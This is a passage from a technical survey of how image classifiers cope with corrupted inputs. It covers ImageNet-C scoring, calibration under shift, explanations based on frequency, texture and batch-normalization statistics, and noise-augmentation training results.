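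The claim also covers architectures only up to ResNet. DenseNet, which combines features from more layers, and ResNeXt, which combines parallel branches, did better in the same 2019 tests. DenseNet-121 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite a higher clean error, so clean accuracy can't explain the improvement. ResNeXt-50 is one point better than ResNet-50 on clean images and 8.5 points better on mCE. Multigrid networks, which process an image at several scales at once, reached an mCE of 73.3 with a clean error of 24.6%. The step from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 suggests that size helped too, and CondenseNet, a small, heavily pruned network, did worse than larger networks of similar accuracy.

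Someone choosing a network for a foggy car park needs to know its error in fog, so mCE or plain average error is a better guide than relative mCE. Relative mCE suits someone who knows a network's clean accuracy and wants to know how much of it the network will lose under corruption. Later researchers prefer effective robustness, which compares a network's accuracy on corrupted images with what its clean accuracy would predict.

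### Flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich score perturbation robustness, the stability of a network's answers, on ImageNet-P, which turns each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames. The ten kinds of sequence include some in which the picture slides, rotates, tilts or changes scale slightly in each frame, and others in which it brightens or gathers snow. The flip probability is the share of adjacent frame pairs in which the network's answer changes from one frame to the next.

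Suppose a network labels six frames fox, fox, dog, dog, dog, fox. The label changes in two of the five adjacent pairs, so the flip probability is 2/5, or 40%. For noise sequences, it is calculated by comparing each later label with the first, because each frame is a separate noisy copy of the clean photograph and the order is arbitrary. If these six frames were a noise sequence, three of the five later labels would differ from "fox", giving 60%.

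ResNet-18's flip probability of 15.6% on scale changes means that its prediction switches about once every six or seven steps. Over 30 steps, that amounts to between four and five changes of prediction for an object that has only grown or shrunk slightly. Dividing ResNet-18's flip probability by AlexNet's, which is 23.5%, gives a flip rate of 66%. The average of the flip rates over all ten kinds of perturbation is the mean flip rate, or mFR. ResNet-18 has an mFR of 72.8 and ResNet-50 has 58.0, so stability had improved markedly since AlexNet even though relative mCE had not improved.

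Flip probability does not depend on the correct label, so a change from a wrong prediction to the right one halfway through a sequence raises it as much as a change from right to wrong.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also score changes in the network's five likeliest labels. Swapping the fifth and sixth labels counts as 1, swapping the first two as 2, and reversing all five as 12. This score and mFR can rank networks differently. Adding batch normalization to VGG-19 made it less stable by the top-five score, which rose from 78.6 to 80.5, but slightly more stable by mFR, which fell from 66.9 to 65.1. The often-repeated finding that batch normalization harms stability therefore depends on the reshuffling of runner-up labels.

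### What the averages hide

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 averages corruption errors ranging from 57 on brightness to 89 on glass blur. Its plain error rates vary more, from 32% on brightness to about 77% on impulse noise, because AlexNet also had a much higher error rate on impulse noise than on brightness. Corruption errors can also reverse the order of difficulty. ResNet-50 has a higher corruption error on elastic distortion (85) than on Gaussian noise (80), but it mislabels 55% of the distorted images and 71% of the noisy ones.

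Summing the error over severity levels hides how performance declines as severity increases. In the invented example, a model with an error of 54% at all five levels would have the same corruption error as the one whose error rises from 30% to 85%. The first would be a poor choice for a camera used mostly in light haze, and the second for one often used in thick fog.

A model can also lower its mCE considerably by improving only on related corruptions. Three of the 15 types are noise, and a method that helps with one often helps with all three. Halving ResNet-50's errors on noise alone would lower its mCE from 76.7 to about 68.5, close to that of ResNeXt-50, which is better on a wide range of corruptions. The benchmark's instructions, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, are to check results on all 15 types, since some methods help with certain corruptions and hurt with others.

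Weighting all corruptions equally is the largest simplification in the mCE, because how often each corruption occurs depends on the use. VGG-19 with batch normalization has a lower (better) mCE than ResNet-18, 81.6 to 84.7. It is well ahead on fog, 69 to 78, but behind on pixelation, 85 to 80. A road authority concerned about fog should therefore pick VGG-19, and an archive of enlarged thumbnails should pick ResNet-18, but both would pick VGG-19 if they relied on mCE. Anyone who has the separate scores and knows roughly how often each corruption occurs in their images can compute a more useful average in a few minutes.

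### Confidence under corruption

None of these scores accounts for a classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top class. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. If it stays calibrated on corrupted images, a system can use low confidence to identify likely errors and pass those images to a person. Two networks with the same mCE may differ greatly in how well calibrated they are on corrupted images.

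The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of images in group b and N is the total. Suppose a network gives 60 images a confidence of 90% and gets 48 right, then gives 40 images a confidence of 60% and gets 24 right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the ECE is 6%. Now add fog and let the confidences stay as they were while the correct answers fall to 36 and 16. The gaps grow to 30 and 20 points and the ECE to 26%.

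In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured accuracy and calibration under 16 corruption types at five severity levels, using a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. As severity rose, accuracy fell on both datasets and calibration got worse, because the networks' confidence did not fall enough to match their accuracy.

The standard remedy at the time was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose the number using clean held-out images. This works well on other clean images and under mild corruption, but in these tests calibration error rose steeply as corruption increased. A number chosen on clean images evidently does not lower confidence enough on badly corrupted ones.

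Ensembles performed best under corruption. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten networks separately from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. When corruption leads the networks to different answers, the average becomes less confident. Five networks gave most of the benefit. To test whether the gain came from size alone, they also trained single networks with twice as many filters, which were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption.

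ECE should be reported with accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier that assigns a probability of 10% to each of the ten classes for every image is perfectly calibrated but useless. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels, which penalizes both uninformative and overconfident predictions.

*Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) uses the same 16 corruption types and five severity levels, with networks trained only on clean images. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) addresses the weakness of temperature scaling by calibrating on corrupted images. It applies one known corruption at increasing strengths to the calibration images, then either pools all the strengths or uses unlabelled images from the new setting to pick the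 closest match. The method needs no retraining, but it does not make the network's predictions more accurate. It improved calibration on other synthetic corruptions and on natural shifts, which suggests that the correction depends more on how badly an image is corrupted than on the type of corruption.

### Where the leaderboards stand

RobustBench, a public ranking by Croce and colleagues, reports average accuracy on corrupted images alongside clean accuracy, without using AlexNet as a baseline. As of May 2026, DeiT-B ranked first in its ImageNet-C table at 67.55%. The best ResNet-50 scored 53.28%, the standard ResNet-50 39.48% and AlexNet 21.12%. The newest entry was from April 2022, so the ranking is of little use for judging recent models.

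CIFAR-10-C leaves less room for improvement. In the August 2025 RobustBench table, two entries tied for first at 92.78% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for an ordinarily trained network. One of the two, an ensemble of heavily pruned networks, scored 96.56% on clean images, so corruption lowered its accuracy by less than four points. Another network, which scored 85.04%, had trained on Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, according to a note in the table.

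Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard uses mCE and includes only ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard ImageNet data, so architecture and extra data don't affect the ranking. The best entry in the copy on Ecosyste.ms has an mCE of 53.6, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training. The repository's last update was in August 2022. *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, a list that accepts submitted results, includes models without these restrictions. Its top entry, from April 2023, is *DINOv2*, a large transformer trained on additional images, with an mCE of 28.2.

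Small differences between scores from different tables are unreliable. One group measured an mCE of 80.6 for an ordinary ResNet-50, while the leaderboard lists 76.7. The group's improved network scored 74.3, which is 6.3 points better than its own baseline but only 2.4 points better than the leaderboard's. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, note that papers prepare the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and they specify whose AlexNet errors they divide by. They also report plain average error, which removes at least the differences caused by the choice of AlexNet errors. Until May 2022, RobustBench resized and cropped ImageNet-C images that were already the right size, and correcting this swapped the top two entries.

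ImageNet-C scores may not measure the same quantity. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, has separate tables for severity level 3 only, severity level 5 only and single corruptions, some in accuracy and some in error. A score of 62 could be the accuracy on Gaussian noise at the highest severity, or a mean corruption error (mCE) about equal to ResNeXt-101's.

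## Why image models fail on corrupted inputs

Severe corruption can make some errors unavoidable, but it does not explain all of them. When researchers tested people and networks on the same corrupted images, people recognized many that the networks got wrong.

Later work offered several explanations. Networks may depend on fine detail that people barely notice and that corruption easily destroys, or on the texture of objects, whereas people rely on shape. Corruption may also shift the values inside a network outside their training range, so that its later layers stop working properly.

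### Early comparisons with people

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online and asked them to tell ten breeds of dog apart. Participants studied 25 example photographs of each breed and could look at them again during the test. Each test photograph appeared first with its heaviest blur or noise, and a milder version followed only if the participant got it wrong. This order kept people from identifying a damaged picture by remembering a clearer version. Three ImageNet networks (VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50) went through the same procedure.

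In Dodge and Karam's study, people averaged 92.9% on clean photographs, about the same as the networks. On blurred and noisy photographs, people did much better than the networks, even those with extra training on the same kind of damage. In a trial run, people still did well under noise with a standard deviation of 100 on the 0–255 scale, about the strength of ImageNet-C's most severe level, so Dodge and Karam raised the maximum to 200. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks did the opposite. Under heavy damage, the networks without extra training assigned most pictures to one or two dog breeds. Their mistakes hardly correlated with people's.

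Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran a larger laboratory comparison of people and networks, with 12 kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials. Observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks also made only one pass over each image. They chose among 16 broad categories such as dog, car and bottle. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did slightly better on low contrast and much better on noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time.

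An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), measured the gap between people and networks by the corruption strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. People reached that point at visibly stronger noise than AlexNet, GoogLeNet or VGG-16 did. This measure avoids averaging over arbitrary severity levels, but it does not identify the cause of the gap.

To look for a cause, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks directly on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion, so the architecture could do the task and the images contained enough information. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. Networks trained on eight distortions at once were highly accurate on all eight, but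 scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise left out of training. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether a network trained on a corruption can outperform people on it. Their conditions probably explain much of the difference. Dodge and Karam gave their networks extra training on 250 dog photographs and let participants take as long as they liked. Geirhos and colleagues trained on about a fifth of ImageNet and gave people 200 milliseconds. Both studies used networks from 2016 or earlier, and the LAION-C paper has since reported a human comparison for newer models.

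### Fine detail that people cannot see

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark stripes repeats across an image. The stripes fade gradually into one another and can run in any direction. A pattern that repeats once makes one side of the image light and the other dark. In an image 32 pixels wide, the pattern can repeat at most 16 times, with light and dark alternating at every pixel.

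Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each one the image contains. Low frequencies form the broad areas of light and colour, such as sky and shadow, and account for most of the content of an ordinary photograph. High frequencies form fine detail, such as fur, grain and sharp edges. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which leaves a blurry picture, and a high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail.

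In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Photographs reduced to their lowest frequencies looked like globs of colour, but a network still classified over 30% of them correctly. When only high frequencies remained, a network classified over 50% correctly, although people could barely see the images until the researchers increased the contrast. Random guessing among a thousand classes would score 0.1%. Photographs therefore contain much information about their subjects in detail that people cannot see.

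Training rewards a network for using any cue that predicts the label. Yin and colleagues cite the example of a set of handwritten digits altered so that the position of a single pixel reveals the label. A network trained on it does poorly when that pixel is removed, because it never had to learn the shapes of the digits. Networks could rely on invisible detail in photographs in the same way. However, the networks in the filtering experiment were trained only on such detail, so their success does not show that a network trained on whole photographs relies on it.

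### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues tested ordinary networks with a method that damages one frequency at a time:

1. Choose one wave pattern U, with a particular frequency and direction, and scale it to an l2 norm of 1.
2. Multiply the pattern by a fixed size v and add it to or subtract it from each test image at random, treating the three colours separately. The new image is x + r·v·U, where r is 1 or −1.
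3. Measure the network's error on the changed images.
4. Colour one square of a grid according to that error. The position of the square gives the frequency and direction of the wave, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.
5. Repeat for every wave.

Every wave has the same size, so any pattern in the map comes from frequency and direction alone. Yin and colleagues used a size of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet. On both datasets, ordinarily trained networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation (training on noisy copies of the images) made networks far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less so at the very lowest. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. When Yin and colleagues added random noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network made fewer than half as many errors as the networks trained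 with Gaussian augmentation or adversarial training.

The same transform shows which frequencies a corruption changes. Researchers subtract the original image from the corrupted one, transform the difference and average the results over many images. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of it is high-frequency than in a photograph. Blur mostly removes high frequencies. Fog and loss of contrast mostly change low ones, because fog adds a smooth haze over the scene and low contrast shifts large light and dark areas towards grey.

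If frequency explains why networks respond differently to these corruptions, filtering the input should raise accuracy on some and lower it on others. Yin and colleagues put a fixed filter in front of a ResNet-50 during training and testing. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet corruptions applied in memory, averaged over five severity levels.

| Images | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | Gaussian augmentation |
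|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 69.6% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% | 52.9% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 35.8% |

The results for these corruptions all match what the frequency account predicts. A network that never receives fine detail loses nothing when blur removes it, but relies more on the low frequencies that fog and low contrast disturb. The high-pass filter, which removed less than 1% of the wave patterns, had the opposite effect. Gaussian augmentation has similar effects to the low-pass filter, which suggests that it trains a network to ignore fine detail.

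Sensitivity to high frequencies explains failures on noise less well. The low-pass filter keeps a square of 45 by 45 frequencies out of 224 by 224, so it removes about 96% of the energy (the squared l2 norm) of noise spread evenly across frequencies. Yet it raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by only 4 points, while Gaussian augmentation raises it by 25. Training on noise must therefore do more than reduce a network's reliance on high frequencies, perhaps by also making it more robust to noise in the frequencies it still uses.

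In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) tested the account by penalizing abrupt differences between neighbouring values in the first layer's output, which forces the layer to respond less to fine detail. They trained their networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with AugMix, a varied form of data augmentation. Adding the penalty lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%. Error fell on high-frequency corruptions but rose on fog, contrast and brightness, and error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%. The networks they compared used the same augmentation, so the shift towards lower frequencies probably caused both the gains and the losses.

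### A failed prediction about fog

If frequency alone explained these failures, training on noise with fog's frequency content should help with fog. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly CIFAR-10-C's fog changes each frequency and generated random noise with the same average strengths. They trained a network on images with this "fog noise" and tested it on the benchmark's fog images.

| Training | Fog level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
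|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| With fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Training on fog noise lowered accuracy on fog at every strength, by 28 points at the strongest, even though the network's heat map showed that it had become more robust to low-frequency waves. A network can therefore get worse on fog while improving on the individual waves that supposedly represent it.

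Yin and colleagues suggest that high and low frequencies are not interchangeable. Photographs hold most of their content in low frequencies, so a network can do without the high ones but not the low ones. Another possible reason is that the fog program also reduces the photograph's contrast. Random noise cannot imitate that, even if its average strength matches the fog's at every frequency, because it has no connection with the picture underneath. A network trained on fog noise is therefore trained on full-contrast photographs with added clutter, then tested on washed-out ones.

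The frequency account is therefore most useful for high-frequency corruptions. Developers can use it to anticipate that a method that helps with noise may reduce accuracy in fog, but they can't use it to determine which training images would make a network robust to fog.

### Adversarial perturbations at every frequency

Researchers have often assumed that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies. Several proposed defences compress each image as a JPEG before classification to try to remove the perturbation.

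Yin and colleagues checked this with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that builds a perturbation in many small steps along the network's gradients. The perturbations that fooled an ordinarily trained network were spread evenly over the frequencies, so they were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. Those that fooled an adversarially trained network shifted towards low frequencies and resembled the content of natural images. These measurements depend on the attack, because another search method can produce perturbations with different frequency content.

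Removing high frequencies does not protect an ordinary network from an attacker who knows about the compression. The heat map shows that the network is also fragile at almost all other frequencies, so the attacker can search among the lower ones instead. Even adding a single wave of size 24, which requires no gradients, can lower accuracy on ImageNet to below 10% while people still recognize the subject.

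### Texture instead of shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that people recognize a cat by its outline and the arrangement of its parts, while ImageNet networks rely largely on the texture of its fur. Noise, rain and snow easily break up texture but leave the overall shape intact, so relying on shape should make recognition more robust.

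The simplest test is to remove texture altogether. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on line drawings made from photographs. But the networks had been trained on photographs and had never seen such pictures, so they might have done worse only because the pictures were unfamiliar.

Geirhos and colleagues built images in which the shape and texture belong to different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. The four networks in the study classified all the source pictures correctly. Ten people and the networks then sorted the images into 16 categories, and the researchers told the people that there was no right or wrong answer.

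| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages include only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. A substantial share of answers matched neither, because many of the automatically made images were hard for both people and networks. The gap between people and networks is still too wide to be explained by excluding those answers.

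Texture is also an effective cue on ImageNet. BagNets are modified ResNet-50 networks that can only add up evidence from small patches. With patches 9 pixels square, their top five predictions included the correct label for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. A network can thus achieve most of ResNet-50's top-five accuracy on clean photographs without relating one part of an object to another.

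The preference for texture comes from the training images rather than the architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on stylized images, whose textures give no clue to the class, it classified images by shape 81% of the time. It also withstood most distortions better than the ordinary network, although blur harmed it more. Blur may harm a network that relies on outlines because it removes the high frequencies that make edges sharp. Relying on shape is therefore different from relying on low frequencies, even though both kinds of network resist noise better than an ordinary one.

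Across networks, a stronger preference for shape does not predict greater robustness. AlexNet chose shape about twice as often as ResNet-50, yet it makes many more errors on ImageNet-C. Stylized training increases the preference for shape, but it also exposes the network to a huge variety of colours and surfaces, which might explain part of the greater robustness. The experiments establish that ordinary ImageNet networks prefer texture, but not how much of the loss of accuracy under fog or noise is due to that preference.

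### Shifted statistics inside the network

Two groups showed in 2020 that networks can recover part of the accuracy they lose on corrupted images without retraining, which suggests that corruption does not destroy all the cues the networks rely on.

Their method uses batch normalization, a step in many image networks of the 2010s. Each layer of such a network slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Batch normalization puts every feature map on a common scale by computing

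z′ = (z − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the map's values and σ is their standard deviation. During training, the network computes μ and σ from each batch of images. In use, it normally applies fixed values recorded over the whole training set.

The fixed mean and standard deviation no longer match the filter's outputs when the images change. Suppose the outputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs. An output of 3 is then normalized to (3 − 2)/1 = 1, one standard deviation above the mean. If low contrast halves every output, the 3 becomes 1.5, and normalizing it with the recorded statistics gives (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5. The later layers therefore receive a below-average value for a pattern that is as prominent in the scene as before. The corrupted images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and using these instead gives (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, the same value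 as on the clean photographs.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed the batch normalization statistics on ImageNet-C, separately for each corruption type and severity level. This requires corrupted images but no labels, and it leaves the network's learned weights unchanged. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2. All 25 ImageNet networks in a standard software library improved, most by around 10 points of mCE. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found similar gains with a separate implementation, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%. They report that a few images, such as 32, are enough.

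A handful of images gives unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the recorded ones:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_recorded + n/(N + n) · μ_new

Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how much weight the recorded value keeps. The same formula applies to the variance σ². With N at 16, a single corrupted image gets a weight of only 1/17, but this still lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Without blending, the adapted network needed about eight images to match the unadapted one.

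Schneider and colleagues conclude that shifted means and variances can mostly explain the loss of accuracy on corrupted images, but the recovery from correcting them is too small to support "mostly". ResNet-50 loses about 37 points of accuracy between clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C, and replacing the recorded statistics with those of the corrupted images restores 11.5 of them, less than a third. More of the loss can be avoided, since a ResNet-50 trained with better data augmentation reached 64.5% after the same adaptation. Schneider and colleagues also found that the loss grows with the distance between the recorded statistics and those of the corrupted images, but harsher corruption would increase both even if one did not cause the other. The partial recovery does show that some useful cues survive corruption and that the network mishandles them, so destroyed texture or fine detail cannot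 explain the whole loss.

Networks without batch normalization also fail on corrupted images, so it is not the root of the problem. ResNet-50 networks trained with two alternative techniques scored an mCE of about 72, which is better than the unadapted batch-normalized network's 76.7 but much worse than the adapted network's 62.2. Schneider and colleagues infer that corruption shifts the internal values of these networks too, but that the shift is harder to correct without recorded statistics. Most vision transformers have the same limitation because they normalize each image by itself.

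### When new statistics do not help

Recomputed statistics help when many images share the same kind of damage, such as those from a car driving through a sandstorm or a factory camera with dirt on its lens. To test what happens when the damage varies, Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions and severity levels of ImageNet-C. They also tried other collections of images, with these results for an ordinary ResNet-50.

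| Test images | Error, recorded statistics | Error, new statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 60.8% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions mixed | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied poses and settings) | 78.2% | 76.0% |

In the mixed set, the average over foggy, noisy and blurred images fits none of them well, and the benefit disappears. The benefit is also small on ObjectNet, because its photographs differ from ImageNet's in ways that vary from one picture to the next. On ImageNet-A, a set of undamaged photographs that ImageNet networks misclassify, the error stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the cues the networks have learned, which rescaling cannot correct.

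The benefit also vanished with more training data. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet improved from an mCE of 66.6 to 56.7. With prior training on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same architecture went only from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Training on so many varied images apparently makes a network's internal statistics stable under corruption. Those networks still made about half as many errors as AlexNet, so their remaining errors had some cause other than shifted means and variances.

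*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues about CLIP, a model trained on web data to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images of similar things get similar embeddings. As corruption becomes more severe, the embeddings move closer together, both within each class and between classes, which Bao and colleagues call "embedding variance collapse". Errors become more likely if the distances between classes shrink faster than the spread within them, because the embedding of a corrupted cat image is then almost as close to those of dogs as to those of other cats. If every distance shrank by the same factor, the classes would remain just as easy to separate.

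## Training on corrupted images

Developers usually train image networks on randomly flipped and cropped copies of photographs, which teaches the networks to recognize a car whether it faces left or right. Developers can also add Gaussian noise to the training images, a method called Gaussian augmentation. This greatly improves accuracy on noisy images, but its effect on other corruptions ranges from a large gain to a serious loss, depending on how much noise is added and to how many images.

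### Adding noise to the training pictures

Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on noisy ImageNet photographs. Each time a photograph came up in training, their program took four steps:

1. It drew a noise strength σ at random between 0 and 0.4.
2. It added a separate random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the image.
3. It passed the noisy picture to the network along with the original label.
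4. It adjusted the network's parameters to make that label more likely.

The noise was new on each of the 130 passes through the training set, so the network received 130 different versions of each photograph. The range of strengths covers all five levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the strongest of which is 0.38.

The table compares this network with an ordinarily trained one, with the corruptions applied in memory and accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

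| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | +27.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | +28.4 |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% | +9.0 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% | +7.4 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | +3.1 |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% | +0.2 |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | −6.2 |
| Average of 11 types | 45.0% | 52.6% | +7.6 |

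The average leaves out Gaussian noise, because the network trained on it, and the three corruption types whose code Ford and colleagues could not run. It still includes shot noise and impulse noise, which account for about two thirds of the rise. Without those two, average accuracy rises from 46.4% to 49.4%.

The frequency explanation in the previous section probably accounts for the noise-trained network's losses on fog and contrast, which grow with severity. At the mildest contrast level, it is less than two points behind the ordinary network, but at the most severe it scores 2.8% against 9.7%.

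On CIFAR-10 the side effects are much larger. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise of σ = 0.1 raised a network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the usual summary score for robustness, from 76.3% to 81.2%. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4% at the most severe contrast level, and from 76.6% to 38.0% at the most severe fog level. Raising σ to 0.4 lowered the average to 74.7%, below that of the network trained without noise.

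Noise training also reduces accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, clean accuracy dropped from 75.9% to 74.2% at σ = 0.4 and to 72.4% at σ = 0.8.

A network trained on noisy images may still do poorly on new photographs with the same noise. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15, 1.5 times the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C. It labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise. The noise was new on every pass, so the network cannot have memorized the noisy images. It had apparently learned to recognize the 50,000 specific training photographs through noise, which is easier than learning to recognize noisy images of each class in general. At σ = 0.25, test accuracy fell to 62.2%, while training accuracy stayed above 99%.

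On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs, training with noise did not widen the gap between training and test accuracy. Ordinary training gave 91.5% accuracy on clean training images and 75.9% on clean test images, while training with noise at σ = 0.4 gave 78.3% and 65.2%. Adding photographs to CIFAR-10 might therefore help more than adding more noise.

### The disagreement over transfer

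A training method that helps only with the corruption used in training has limited value, because nobody can predict every way a camera's images will be corrupted. In an early study from 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues found that networks trained on some kinds of blur could fail on others. Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 experiments, described in the previous section, showed that training on one type of noise may not even help with another.

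Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reported that training with well-tuned Gaussian noise also helps with many other corruptions. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding noise to half the images in each training batch and leaving the rest clean. Of the noise strengths they tried, σ = 0.5 worked best.

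Accuracy on the released ImageNet-C files rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Accuracy on the corruptions other than the three noise types rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the benefit extended beyond noise. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 points. A similar training method raised accuracy on a corrupted set of handwritten digits from 86.9% to 92.4%.

Scores improved on nine of the 12 corruption types other than noise, with gains of about 11 points on glass blur, 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression. Scores on brightness and contrast did not change, and fog fell by about 2 points. Ford and colleagues saw larger losses on fog and contrast when they applied the corruptions in memory. On the released files, their noise-trained network scored almost the same as the ordinary one on both fog and contrast, so the small losses here are not due to careful tuning.

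Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to transfer partly to the much heavier noise that Geirhos and colleagues used. Geirhos and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch. When Rusak and colleagues tried that with Gaussian noise, they got worse results than with fine-tuning.

Ford and colleagues found only a small gain in accuracy on the same released files, from 38.8% to 42.7%. They used a different architecture, Inception v3, so Rusak and colleagues tried their own recipe on it. With σ at 0.4, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 49.5%, so the architecture does not explain the difference. The recipes also differed in other ways. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned, kept half of each batch clean and used a single noise strength instead of drawing one at random for each image. The comparison does not show how much each of these choices contributed.

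The researchers chose σ by its score on ImageNet-C, which includes Gaussian noise. This could inflate the score, but probably not by much, because they had only one number to choose. They also trained a network on speckle noise, one of the extra corruptions set aside for development, and it reached 46.4%. That is a gain of seven points without training on any of the 15 test corruptions, though speckle noise resembles the three noise types among them.

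Training on one corruption can help with others. The benefit is largest for corruptions that alter fine detail, as noise does, and small or absent for those that change the overall lighting of the image.

### Overfitting to the noise strength

Leaving half of each batch clean matters a great deal. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their loss on test images at every noise strength from 0 to 0.1. (The loss, which training reduces, is high when a network gives the correct label a low probability.) For a network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image, the loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides. The network did worse when the test images had more noise than its training images, as expected, but also when they had less.

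This happens because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, the length of a noise pattern is almost always close to σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. At σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, that is 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.77. Noise changes some values a lot and others hardly at all, but these differences average out over 3,072 values. Almost all noisy copies of a photograph therefore lie on a thin shell around it, about 2.77 away. Training only on this shell doesn't ensure that a network works well inside it, where the photograph itself and its mildly noisy copies lie.

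Clean images in each batch fill in the centre. Kireev and colleagues compared two versions of the method:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | σ | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Noise on every image | 0.05 | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Noise on half of each batch | 0.1 | 93.2% | 85.0% |

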